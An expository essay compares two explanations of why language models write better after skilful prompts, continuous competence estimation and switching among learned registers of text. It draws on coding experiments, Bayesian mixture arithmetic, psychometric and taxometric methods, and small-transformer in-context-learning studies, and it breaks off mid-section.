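# Graded competence or memorized registers: two explanations of why language models write better after better prompts

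## Why a better prompt gets better output, and two explanations

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of human writing, including books, web pages, forum threads and source code. This stage makes the model a *predictor*, meaning it is trained to give high probability to whatever actually came next. A user supplies an opening, called the prompt, and the program continues it by repeatedly drawing a likely next piece and adding it to the text.

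A language model tends to write better when its prompt is written skilfully than when it is written clumsily. This change in output quality, when the prompt suggests a more or less competent author, is the *prompt-quality effect*. One explanation is that the model estimates the author's competence on a continuous scale. Another is that it recognises one of many kinds of writing it has learned and reproduces the quality that kind had in the training data.

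### The same question after good code and after bad code

Chen and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this clearly in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, using Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public Python code from the website GitHub. They took 158 short programming problems, each with a written description of the task and a set of tests that a correct program must pass. For 30 of the problems, they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count or a single mistyped character. Code with bugs like these often runs without an error message but returns a wrong answer. They then gave Codex each problem preceded by three other solved problems. For the same problem, the three solutions were sometimes all correct and sometimes all buggy.

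Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. A comment telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped a little but did not close the gap. Codex also did worse with no solved problems in the prompt than with correct ones, so good code seems to raise quality in addition to bad code lowering it, though part of the improvement may come simply from having worked examples to follow.

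Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that the bugs mattered much by merely confusing the model, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs. The trend with model size also suggests that confusion isn't the main cause. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, reports that larger Codex models still wrote more correct code after buggy prompts than smaller ones did, but fell further short of their own performance on clean prompts. If the bugs merely confused the models, that gap should shrink as the models get better at programming, whereas getting better at imitation would widen it.

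### Why prediction rewards an inference about the author

Suppose, as an invented example, that half the files in a training collection come from careful programmers, who put a bug in one function out of twenty, and half from careless ones, who put a bug in every second function. A predictor that ignores who is writing can only forecast the average bug rate, 27.5%, but one that takes account of the last three functions can do much better. Three bugs in a row are a thousand times likelier from a careless programmer than from a careful one, so the chance of a bug in the fourth function is then about 50%. After three clean functions, it is about 11%. Training adjusts a model toward whatever predicts best, so it pushes the model to pick up and use clues about the source of a text.

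The same arithmetic explains why a predictor that can write a correct function often won't. After a page of careless work, flawless code is unlikely to come next. Chen and colleagues expected a model like Codex to complete "confused code with confused code" regardless of how well it could program. The model's knowledge of programming limits how good its code can be, and the prompt affects how much of that knowledge appears in the output.

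The *implied author* is the kind of writer or player, as far as the prompt reveals it, whose next words or moves the model is predicting. The term applies if the numbers inside the model differ after careful and careless code in a way that changes what the model writes next. The implied author need not be a real person, and the model need not have anything like an opinion about it.

This argument doesn't settle whether the clues indicate a level of skill or a type of author. The example used two types to keep the arithmetic short. The inference would be just as useful if programmers varied continuously from excellent to awful, and the Codex result fits either case.

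Some results that look like the prompt-quality effect probably have other causes. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a far larger drop in performance than one would expect from imitation alone. When the half-written function that four models had to finish contained a potential bug, the share of single attempts that passed the tests fell from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1% on one problem set. But the models had to work around the bug to succeed. The paper conjectures that they either did not react to such a small change or reacted but could not find a workaround, and neither conjecture involves who wrote the code.

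Memory is another possible cause. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code leading up to a line where a real Java project had once contained a bug. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of those lines correctly, compared with 29.85% for ordinary code, and on average 44.44% of the models' bugs were exact copies of the original bug. Lines where programmers made mistakes are probably harder to begin with. An exact copy of an old bug also looks more like recall of a particular file than an estimate of a programmer's skill.

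Current products may also show less of the effect. For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of code repositories that behaved alike but differed in tidiness, and ran Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code on 33 tasks, for 660 runs in all. The agent passed the tests equally often on tidy and messy code, but on tidy code it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes the analyser they used to measure tidiness and would have benefited more from a finding that tidy code raised pass rates. Unlike in the Codex experiment, the messy code worked, and the model had been trained further to act as a helpful assistant. Either difference could explain why the messy code did not make the agent's output worse.

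### The two readings

The *graded-competence reading* holds that the model keeps a continuous estimate of the implied author's skill. Evidence in the prompt raises or lowers this estimate, which in turn raises or lowers the quality of the output on whatever subject the text takes up next. Similarly, someone who listens through a wall to a stranger playing the piano has a fair idea after a minute of how good the player is, and could predict how well the next piece will go, even one the listener has never heard.

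A *register* is a recognizable variety of text tied to a situation, such as a forum reply, a textbook proof or a beginner's code. The *register reading* holds that the predictor switches among many learned registers, each with the quality it had in the training data. On this reading, the buggy solutions made the prompt look like a beginner's exercises, which have bugs in them, but did not lower any setting inside Codex. When a prompt is ambiguous, the predictor spreads its probabilities over several registers.

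The term comes from linguistics, where it is a little narrower. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, define a variety of language as a population of texts identified by external factors, mainly the social background of the people who produce them (dialect), the social context (register) and the period. Skill is not one of these factors and enters only indirectly, because some contexts attract better writers or give writers more time.

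Some possibilities lie between the two explanations. A model might have separate, continuous estimates of skill in programming, arithmetic and prose, with none affecting the others. Or it might first recognise a register and then estimate quality within it, so that forum replies and proofs each range from worse to better but share no common scale. Grieve and colleagues give a reason to take this mixed picture seriously. They describe varieties of language as nested inside one another, down to the language of a single individual, and say that one variety may shade gradually into the next. A model with many closely spaced registers, differing mostly in quality, would behave almost exactly like a model with a single continuous scale of quality, at least within the range of its training data.

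Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by checking whether output quality can fall between the levels of familiar kinds of text, and whether evidence of skill in one subject changes quality in another. They can also check whether quality follows skill or style when the two conflict, and whether it keeps rising past the level of the best author in the training data.

### Where the graded picture came from

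Both explanations build on an idea that took shape in 2022, that a predictor imitates whatever process produced the text it is given. The pseudonymous writer Janus set this out in an essay that called such models simulators. Janus distinguished the trained model from the characters in its output, comparing the model to a set of physical laws and the characters to things that move under those laws. One model can produce characters with any goals and any level of ability up to its own. A stupid answer could therefore come from a prompt that called for a stupid character or from a model too weak to produce a clever one.

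In the discussion under the essay, Janus reported that fifteen minutes of tinkering with a prompt would almost always make GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, do a task better, and that GPT-3 could do much more than ordinary prompts showed. This was an impression from long use, not a measurement. Janus also thought that an unfamiliar style could fail to bring out the relevant knowledge, which would make the output worse even if the character was supposed to be just as clever.

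A forum reader argued that an average prompt calls up a mind about as intelligent as the average text in the training data, so a large enough model should also contain a mind able to write advanced physics papers and great novels. That conclusion gives the graded picture its appeal. Another reader objected that there are too few great novels for a model to learn from, and that ordinary internet writing swamps them. A reply suggested showing the model a list of works ranked by quality and asking for one that would rank high. The main disagreement is already present in this exchange, which turns on whether a model can extrapolate to higher quality or must have seen enough examples of it.

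Andreas (2022) presented the general idea in an academic paper, *Language Models as Agent Models*, with a toy example. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three equally common kinds of author. The first kind believes one set of statements, the second believes another set, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labels showing which kind of author wrote each one.

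Andreas then examined the network's internals with two methods that are now common. As a network reads a text, it turns each piece into a long list of numbers, called its activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tries to predict some fact from a weighted sum of those numbers. Andreas's probe, applied after the fifth token of an article, identified the type of author correctly 98% of the time. A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers of the same length that they add to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way. They often compute it by subtracting the average activations on one sort of text from those on another. Andreas used a closely related method. He set the network's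 starting state to the average for the first kind of author, and it produced statements of that kind 89% of the time.

The experiment is good evidence that prediction alone can teach a network to infer a text's author. It can't support the graded explanation, because the toy world contained only three types of author. Andreas also describes a case that looks more graded. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found a single unit that tracked how favourable a review was. The unit predicted the reviewers' ratings with 92% accuracy, and forcing it to its highest or lowest value controlled the tone of newly generated reviews. But favourability is different from skill. The ratings in that test were also only positive or negative, and the intervention used only the extremes, so a unit with only two states would have done equally well.

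Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) present the current form of the idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, crediting Andreas and Janus among others. They propose that a model learns in its initial training to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. Their phrase "bank of personas" suggests a catalogue of fixed types, but they also cite work on persona vectors, which are directions in the activations for traits such as sycophancy that researchers can turn up or down. In a comment on *the persona selection model*, a reader describes an alternative that is more like a set of dials. Instead of a probability distribution over characters, the network would contain a general "author simulator" and other circuitry that determines which author properties to feed it. The commenter calls the difference small and subtle,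 but it is most of what is in dispute about competence.

### The case for registers

Grieve and colleagues hold that any language model is a model of the varieties of language in its training data. The register reading starts from this idea, though they do not apply it to skill. Cleo Nardo (2023) does apply it to skill, in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. Many users open a prompt by describing a character as smart and honest. Nardo accepts that this usually helps, but only so far as characters described that way on the actual internet are more likely to answer correctly. If the prompt says that Jane has an IQ of 9000, it resembles bad fiction rather than truthful writing, and geniuses in bad fiction make silly mistakes whenever the plot needs them. Nardo therefore expects the output to mix a character who really is smart with one who is "Hollywood-smart", and expects extravagant praise to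 shift the mixture toward the second. Adding an assurance that the story is true would not help, because the assurance is also part of the text.

If this is right, then past some point, asking for more intelligence gets less of it. Nardo supports this with reasoning but no measurements. A defender of the graded reading can also fairly reply that boasting is poor evidence of skill, so a good estimate of the author's competence should fall when boasting appears. The argument counts against the view that naming a high level is the same as setting one, but it counts less against the view that a level exists. Nardo's own sketch of a chatbot character is a list of traits with a number for each, including "smart" at +0.3.

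A related case comes from *conditioning*. This means fixing part of a model's input, such as a rating or a description of the author, so that its predictions change while its weights (the numbers that training sets) do not. To remedy the trouble with Codex, Chen and colleagues suggested labeling the training code by quality, then having the model continue from the label for high quality. Gwern, in *Virtual Comments*, describes what happened when Oliver Habryka tried something similar with comments from the forum LessWrong, where readers' votes give each comment a score. Highly scored comments often cite evidence or personal experience, so a model conditioned on a high score makes up evidence and experience. Gwern's example is a simulated comment in which "Gwern" claims to have tried an idea over a hundred times without success.

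The score here produced the surface features of good comments without the substance, much as the register explanation predicts. This isn't decisive, because a well-informed commenter would at that point report a fact the model can't know, and even a model with a good estimate of the commenter's skill would lack that fact.

Mark Carrigan (2023), in *ChatGPT as responding to markers of ‘intelligence’*, discusses the popular version of the graded view, taken from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, where a user guesses that ChatGPT estimates your IQ and answers accordingly. Carrigan suspects instead that consistent use of a field's terminology quickly establishes the context of the question, which is a simpler explanation and one based on register. The popular version also confuses the person asking in a chat with the implied author of the answer. A model that pitches its reply to what the questioner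 seems able to follow would give better answers to better prompts without estimating an author's skill.

Farzulla (2025) makes an argument similar to the register argument, but about caution instead of competence. The paper proposes a "Genre Mimicry Hypothesis", which says that a model's warnings and refusals may reflect the style of cautious documents in its training data more than any ethical principle it has learned.

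### What hangs on the answer

If a language model has a continuous estimate of the author's skill, someone might set it higher than any human author has warranted, and the output might improve accordingly. If the model has only a stock of registers, its output can be no better than the best of them, even when the prompt asks for more. Intermediate explanations would allow part of this improvement. If the model has a separate skill scale for each subject, someone could raise them one at a time. If quality is graded within each register, the model might write better proofs than any in its training data without improving at anything else.

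A high setting would not be enough by itself. Marks and colleagues distinguish what a model is simulating from how well it can simulate it, which is limited by the underlying model's abilities. A prompt for a superhuman mathematician might correctly set a very high level and still get ordinary mathematics, because the network cannot do better.

Chess makes the question unusually easy to pose, since a chess player's strength has a number. An *Elo rating* is computed from game results: a player gains points for winning, and more of them for beating a stronger opponent. Only differences between ratings matter. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, a player rated *R*<sub>A</sub> should score on average

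1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400))

against a player rated *R*<sub>B</sub>. A lead of 200 points is worth about 0.76 of a point per game, and a lead of 400 about 0.91. Researchers can write a rating into the input of a chess predictor and measure how strong its moves are. If the best player in its training data had a rating of 2000, a request for 2200 means something definite on the graded reading, and on the register reading it matches nothing that the model has learned.

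## How a graded trait can be told from a mixture of types

A predictor gives a probability to every possible continuation *y* of a prompt *x*. The two readings disagree about how that probability arises, and each fits on one line. On the graded-competence reading,

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, c) p(c | x) dc

The vertical bar means "given", and *c* is the implied author's skill, which can take any value on a scale. The term p(c | x) is the probability of each skill level, given the prompt. The term p(y | x, c) is the probability that an author of skill *c* would continue the prompt with *y*. The integral averages this second term over all skill levels, weighting each level by its probability.

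On the register reading,

p(y | x) = Σ p(k | x) p<sub>k</sub>(y | x)

Here *k* indexes the registers, p(k | x) is the probability that the prompt belongs to register *k*, and p<sub>k</sub>(y | x) is the probability of *y* in that register. The sum runs over all registers.

In both formulas the weights follow Bayes' rule. A skill level or register gets more weight the more common it is in the training text and the more likely it makes the prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula of this kind to explain how language models pick up a task from a few examples. The formula integrates over hidden "concepts" that generate documents. Because the set of concepts can be discrete or continuous, the theory is compatible with either explanation.

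A model that fits such a mixture as well as possible will approximate the weighted average. But *TabMosaic* (2026), a paper on models that generate tables of data, points out that the model need not explicitly identify the task. So even if the first formula predicted a model's output perfectly, the network might not contain a number for skill. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that Xie and colleagues' result holds under specified assumptions about artificial text and is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

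### Two predictors that are right 65% of the time

Suppose a predictor is continuing a list of short questions and answers. It has learned two registers, one with 40% of answers correct and one with 90%, and the prompt leads it to give them equal probability. Its chance of getting the next answer right is ½ × 40% + ½ × 90% = 65%. A predictor that gives all its probability to a single author with 65% accuracy has the same chance. Researchers can't tell the two predictors apart if they ask one question per prompt and average the results.

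The two predictors can be told apart if each writes ten answers in one continuation. Each answer becomes part of the text the predictor continues from, so it is also evidence about the register. The mixture's chance of getting the second answer right rises to 75% if the first was right and drops to 47% if it was wrong, while the single author's chance stays at 65% either way. The mixture's continuations therefore tend to be either good throughout or poor throughout. Only 11% of them have six or seven right answers, compared with 49% of the single author's.

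The variance of the number correct (its average squared distance from the mean) captures the difference. If accuracy has mean *m* and variance *v* across continuations, the variance for *n* answers is

n m (1 − m) + n (n − 1) v

For the single author, *v* is zero and the variance is 10 × 0.65 × 0.35, or about 2.3. For the mixture, accuracy is always 0.25 away from its mean, so *v* is 0.0625, which adds 5.6 to the variance for a total of 7.9.

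When the order of the answers carries no information, an exact Bayesian predictor's own output shouldn't shift its forecasts on average. The 75% and 47% meet this condition because, weighted by how often each case occurs, they average to 65%, the forecast before the first answer. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), work from 2024 derived this condition and found that language models violate it. Real models therefore only approximate the formulas, and a small departure from either formula is weak evidence against it.

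A second difference appears when the prompt itself contains many answers, 65% of them right. The log-odds here are the natural logarithm of the 40% register's probability divided by the 90% register's. Each right answer lowers the log-odds by 0.81, because right answers are 2.25 times as common in the 90% register. Each wrong answer raises them by 1.79, because wrong answers are six times as common in the 40% register. With 65% right, the log-odds rise by about 0.10 per answer on average. After 20 answers the odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of the 40% register, and the predictor's expected accuracy has fallen to 46%. After 100 answers the odds are about 22,000 to 1, and its expected accuracy is 40%.

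A graded estimate that starts with every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally probable gives an expected accuracy of 64% after those 20 answers and 65% after 100. The mixture instead ends up at 40% if fewer than about 69% of the answers in the prompt are right, and at 90% if more are right.

Xie and colleagues' proof uses the same arithmetic. As examples accumulate, every clearly different concept loses weight exponentially relative to the concept that generated the prompt. In a continuous family, some concepts are so similar to the true one that no fixed margin separates them. For that case they prove a weaker result, that the expected error shrinks as each example gets longer. They also assume that the true concept belongs to the family that generated the training text. An author with 65% accuracy is not in the two-register family, so the mixture converges on the closer of the two registers,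 even though neither is correct.

The first sign is ambiguous because a graded predictor may be unsure of *c*. If its estimate is 65% with a standard deviation of 25 points, *v* is again 0.0625 and the variance is again 7.9. A high variance therefore rules out a confident graded estimate but not an uncertain one. The second sign becomes ambiguous with a few more registers. If they are at 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, the same prompt soon leaves only those at 60 and 70% plausible, and they fit almost equally well. After a thousand answers, the predictor with registers would still predict about 64%, while the graded predictor would predict 65%.

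### How few types can imitate a scale

Psychometricians, who study mental tests, have long faced this problem with people. In a latent trait model, everyone has a position on a continuous, unobserved scale of ability, while in a latent class model, everyone belongs to one of a few hidden groups.

A graded trait and a mixture of types can predict exactly the same test results. Follmann (1988), in *Consistent Estimation in the Rasch Model based on Nonparametric Margins*, considered tests with *m* true-or-false items under the Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. He showed that any bounded distribution of ability is equivalent to one with at most (*m* + 2)/2 different values, so six levels of ability are enough for a ten-item test.

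For example, suppose authors' accuracy is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each author gives three answers. The four possible scores, from none right to three right, each have a probability of 25%. Now suppose there are only two kinds of author, equally common, with accuracies of 21.1% and 78.9%. Each score again has a probability of 25%, so we can't distinguish the two cases from three answers per author, however many authors there are. We could with four answers each from enough authors, because the probability of getting exactly two right is 20% with the even spread and 16.7% with the two types.

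Ye and Bickel (2021), in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*, give the general rule for questions of equal difficulty. With *m* answers per author, we can learn only the first *m* moments of the distribution of skill (the averages of *c*, *c*² and so on up to the *m*th power), however many authors we sample. One answer per author gives only the mean, which is why the two 65% predictors looked alike at first. Ye and Bickel also review an older theorem that identifying *K* types takes at least 2*K* − 1 answers per author, which is three answers for two types and eleven for six. But the theorem assumes that there are *K* types, so meeting its condition doesn't show that types exist.

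If every document in a language model's training data held at most ten right-or-wrong answers of the kind Follmann describes, six well-placed registers could give each document exactly the same probability as a continuous scale. Both would fit the training data equally well, and their predictions would differ only on prompts with more evidence of skill than any training document. Real documents contain far more evidence of skill than ten answers, including every choice of word, so imitating a continuous scale exactly would take many more registers, though imitating it approximately might not.

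Longer continuations make it easier to tell a graded trait from a mixture of types. Ye and Bickel show that the distribution of observed scores approaches the true distribution of skill as the number of answers, *m*, grows. The average gap between the two distributions is at most a constant divided by the square root of *m*, so quadrupling the number of answers halves that limit.

Scores that aren't simply right or wrong can also carry more information. A factor model explains scores by one or more continuous traits, and a latent profile model explains them by groups. Both can account for the same pattern of correlations, but *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011) reports that fitting them to the full distribution of scores generally gives different estimates. With two groups and bell-shaped scores within each, the profile model underestimates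 how strongly the scores vary together. The full distribution of output quality is therefore more useful than averages and correlations for telling a graded trait from a mixture of types.

### Looking for a boundary

Taxometrics is a family of methods for deciding whether a set of measurements comes from distinct types or from a continuous trait. One of them, MAMBAC (mean above minus below a cut), sorts people by one measurement. At each point in the sorted list, it then subtracts the average of a second measurement below that point from the average above it. If there are two types, the difference should peak near the boundary between them.

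Real curves are rarely that clear, so researchers compare them with simulated ones. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys*, a study of German adolescents, simulated two populations of 100,000 people, one with types and one with a continuous trait, while keeping features of the real data such as its skewness. The researchers drew 100 samples from each population and measured how far the real curve lay from each set of simulated curves. The comparison curve fit index is the distance from the continuous curves divided by the sum of the distances from both sets. A value near 1 supports types, a value near 0 supports a continuous trait, and a value around 0.5 is inconclusive.

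The method can wrongly indicate two types when researchers recruit extra people from a diagnosed group. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) simulated a purely continuous trait and treated the top 1% as diagnosed. They combined 1,000 people from the general population with 1,000 from the diagnosed group and ran the analysis on three measurements that each tracked the trait closely. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median index was 0.88, which wrongly indicated two types. Without the extra recruits, it was 0.47. A standard clustering method gave the same wrong result with the merged sample, but not with the ordinary one.

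Their review of 14 studies of autism, ADHD and language disorders fits this. They found or suspected merging of this sort in 31 cases, and analyses reported types in 20 of those, compared with 8 of the 54 cases where merging was probably absent. The studies also differed in the conditions they examined, so merging may not explain the whole gap, but the simulation shows that it could.

Experiments on prompts often have this design. Chen and colleagues gave Codex examples that were all correct or all buggy. Two clusters of output quality in such an experiment would be weak evidence for types, because the experimenters supplied only the two extremes of prompt quality. A better design would include prompts at every level of quality in between, or sample many continuations from a single ambiguous prompt.

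Taxometric work also suggests how the people who write training text differ. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) gathered 317 findings about personality and mental disorder, and those favouring a continuous trait outnumbered those favouring types five to one. Studies that used the comparison index were 4.88 times as likely to favour a continuous trait as those that didn't, so many older findings of types are probably spurious. If writing and programming skill are like most other differences between people, the writers in a training collection vary continuously in skill. That makes a graded estimate of skill useful to a predictor, but it doesn't show that the predictor has one, since a modest number of registers can predict the text nearly as well.

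### Skills that rise together without a common cause

Under the graded-competence explanation, one estimate of skill also covers many subjects. The natural evidence for this would be that good code in a prompt improves the proofs and prose that follow it. Psychologists argued over a similar inference a century ago.

Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that the correlations between tests form a pattern he called a hierarchy. In a perfect hierarchy, any two columns of the correlation table are proportional. A single ability that affects scores on every test, to different degrees, produces this pattern. Spearman took the pattern as proof of such an ability, which psychologists now call *g*.

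Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, answered with ten invented "tests", each of which was the total of a set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted toward only one test. The other 36 each counted toward more than one test, but never more than five. The correlation between two tests depends on how many dice they share. For example, one test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, which gives a correlation of 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

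Thomson and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times, with each throw representing one boy in a class of 36. He then applied Spearman's criterion, under which a correlation of 1 between columns of the table indicates a general ability. The correlations for the four pairs of columns that qualified averaged 1.04 (Spearman's correction for sampling error can push the figure above 1). The dice therefore met the criterion, although no factor was common to all ten tests. Thomson also worked out a rival set of tests in which 19 dice counted toward every test. The correlations in the two sets differed by only 0.016 on average, and he estimated that it would take more than a thousand subjects to tell the sets apart.

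Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice in advance. Thomson agreed that the arrangement was not random, but replied that many such arrangements would pass the criterion, so passing it could not prove a general ability. He added that he had not disproved a general ability either.

Thomson later argued that the hierarchy arises naturally when each test draws at random on a large stock of small mental elements, or "bonds". Tredoux (2025), in a commentary that takes Spearman's side, replies that this version assumes what it sets out to explain. If any bond can contribute to any test, each bond is already a small piece of general ability, and the hierarchy follows from that assumption rather than from chance. This objection seems right about the later theory but is weaker against the original dice, none of which contributed to more than half the tests. *Measuring mental capacity*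 (2013) finds a modern version of the bonds model statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two give very different accounts of how the brain works.

Registers in a language model could work like Thomson's dice. One kind of text might combine programming with mathematics, another mathematics with formal prose, and a third prose with history. Good code in the prompt could then improve the output in several subjects without any overall estimate of skill. But every pair of tests in Thomson's arrangement shared at least one die, so the most informative pairs of subjects for an experiment are those that rarely occur together in any familiar kind of text.

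Separate skill scales could produce the same pattern. If people who program well also tend to write well, good code is evidence of good prose, and an ideal predictor would use that evidence even if it rated skill in each subject separately.

### Why training leaves the top of the scale open

The training loss is the quantity that training reduces. For a language model it is the average of −log p(y | x) over the training text, so a predictor does well by giving high probability to what actually came next. If each text comes with a known skill level *c*, the loss is

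L = −∫ q(c) E<sub>c</sub>[log p(y | x, c)] dc

where q(c) is the share of training text at level *c* and E<sub>c</sub> is the average over text written at that level. Above the best author in the data, q(c) is zero. Whatever the predictor does there is multiplied by zero and has no effect on the loss.

The chess predictor described earlier receives a rating as input and has no player above 2000 in its training data. Three versions of it might agree at every rating up to 2000 but differ at 2200, where one plays 200 points better than it does at 2000, another plays the same as it does at 2000, and the third plays at random. All three have the same loss on the training games, so which one training produces depends on the network's structure and on which solutions the training procedure tends to reach.

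The case is slightly different when the predictor has to infer skill from the prompt. Suppose the most accurate authors in the data are right 90% of the time, and a prompt contains hundreds of answers, 99% of them right. An exact Bayesian predictor would start with a probability of zero for every accuracy above 90%. No evidence can raise a zero probability, so the predictor would settle on an accuracy of 90%.

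A simpler predictor might count the right answers and expect 99% accuracy. It would do slightly worse in training because it would give some probability to authors who don't exist, but the penalty per answer would be tiny in long documents. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) makes this distinction between a predictor limited to the tasks it saw in training and one that covers the whole range of possible tasks. The second kind can work from summaries as simple as counts. Experiments with small models trained on known sources can show which kind develops.

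### Four tests

The two readings predict different results for each of the four checks listed earlier.

| Test | What researchers vary | Graded-competence reading | Register reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-level test | Evidence of skill, at levels between those of familiar kinds of text | Quality settles at the level shown | Quality moves to a familiar level |
| Cross-domain test | Evidence of skill in one subject, while measuring quality in another | Quality changes in both | Quality changes only where registers link the two |
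| Style-swap test | Style and correctness, independently of each other | Quality follows correctness | Quality follows style |
| Beyond-range test | The skill setting, raised above the best author in the data | Quality can keep rising | Quality stops at the best register |

The intermediate-level test works best when researchers know which quality levels the training data contain. They could, for example, leave out the middle of the range and see whether a model can still produce text of that quality. Output that skips the missing levels as prompts improve would be good evidence for registers. Individual continuations at the missing levels would rule out a few widely spaced registers. An average at those levels would not be enough, because a mixture of better and worse continuations could produce it.

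A negative result in the cross-domain test is easier to interpret than a positive one. If strong evidence of programming skill does not change the quality of the essays, the model is not applying one estimate to both, though it may still have a graded scale for each. If the essays improve, Thomson's objection applies. Changing the model's internal activations could help, because an experimenter can see whether one direction raises quality in many subjects at once.

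In the style-swap test, style should have some effect even on the graded reading, because it is some evidence of skill. In the earlier example, a style twice as common among the 90% authors as among the 40% authors would shift the log-odds by 0.69, less than a single right answer would. The influence of style should therefore fade once the prompt contains plenty of direct evidence of skill. If polished but wrong answers keep producing better output than clumsy but right ones, that favours the register explanation. The opposite result is less decisive, because correctness can itself be a mark of a register, as when a textbook proof is recognisable partly because it is valid.

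The beyond-range test would reveal much more if quality kept rising above the best author's level than if it stopped. A continued rise would be hard to explain with a fixed stock of registers, provided that researchers choose outputs in the same way at every setting. Sampling from a mixture gives the average accuracy of its members, which can't exceed that of the best one. But always taking the most likely answer can remove occasional mistakes and so raise accuracy without changing the implied author. If quality stopped rising, the model might lack the ability to do better, or it might have a graded scale that training never gave it a reason to extend.

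## Small models trained on text from known sources

Nobody knows whether the people who wrote the web differ by degrees or fall into types. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the training data themselves. They choose the sources, train a small network from scratch, and compare its predictions with those of two ideal predictors, one that treats the sources as a fixed list and one that treats them as samples from a continuous range.

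Most of these experiments use a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. They study in-context learning, in which a network learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In most of them no source is better than any other, so they provide evidence about whether a model learns a list or a range, but little about skill.

### From a list of tasks to a continuous range

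In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict numbers. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. A training sequence contained up to 16 pairs, each with a random list of eight numbers, **x**, and an answer, *y*. To get *y*, the researchers multiplied each entry of **x** by the matching entry of **w**, summed the products and added noise. The network had to predict each answer from the earlier pairs. The researchers drew *M* tasks from a bell-shaped distribution before training, and every training sequence used one of those *M*.

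The first ideal predictor knows the *M* training tasks and assumes that every prompt uses one of them. Its estimate of **w** is a weighted average of the training tasks, in which task *i* has a weight proportional to

exp(−S<sub>i</sub> / 2σ²)

Here S<sub>i</sub> is the sum of the squared errors that task *i* would have made on the pairs so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the register formula with tasks in place of registers. The second ideal predictor, called ridge regression, assumes that **w** could be anything in the bell-shaped distribution. Its estimate is

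(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the lists **x** seen so far, y holds their answers, and I is the identity matrix. The training tasks don't appear in this formula at all.

A simplified case shows how much the two predictors can differ. Suppose a task is a single slope, training included only slopes of 1 and 3, and the prompt has ten pairs with *x* = 1 and *y* = 1.8. With σ² = 0.25, the value in the experiment, the first predictor assigns a slope of 1 about nine million times the probability of a slope of 3, so it estimates 1.00. Ridge regression estimates 18/10.25, or 1.76.

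With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor, doing as well as possible on familiar tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. To find where the change became permanent, Raventós and colleagues fixed the number of tasks and trained on more sequences. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, extra training eventually made the network more like the first predictor. Above the threshold, it made the network more like ridge regression, even though using the list of training tasks would have given a lower training loss. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

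They also gave the network tasks partway between two training tasks, which amounts to an intermediate-level test. After training on 32 tasks, the network did no better on these than the predictor that uses only the list of training tasks. After 1,024 it did better than that predictor but worse than ridge regression, and after 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

A network that remembers many training tasks imprecisely might also handle tasks that fall between them. Raventós and colleagues tested this by building a third predictor, which replaced each training task with a small cloud of similar tasks. They chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better. This is evidence that imprecise memory of closely spaced types doesn't fully explain how a network handles intermediate cases, at least for tasks with eight hidden numbers.

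Xie and colleagues proposed that a model infers a hidden concept from its prompt, and they ran an experiment at the low end of this range. They generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from only five concepts. Transformers trained on these documents became more accurate as the prompt included more examples of a familiar concept, but a four-layer transformer failed when the prompt came from five new concepts. The later regression results would predict this failure with so few sources.

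### Longer training and larger models

Other factors matter besides the number of sources. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of each next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain had its own table of probabilities for ten symbols, and the number of chains in the training data ranged from 4 to 2,048. A network could find the training chains that best fitted the prompt and use their tables, or estimate a new table from the prompt alone.

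After 839 training steps, the error on new chains dropped abruptly at about 64 training chains, and above that number the network did almost as well on new chains as on familiar ones. With 128 chains, the network learned to handle new chains but got worse at them with further training, while remaining good at the familiar ones. A network four times as wide needed 1,024 chains, rather than about 64, before it used the general method. Park and colleagues note that this conflicts with earlier work in which wider networks generalized more readily.

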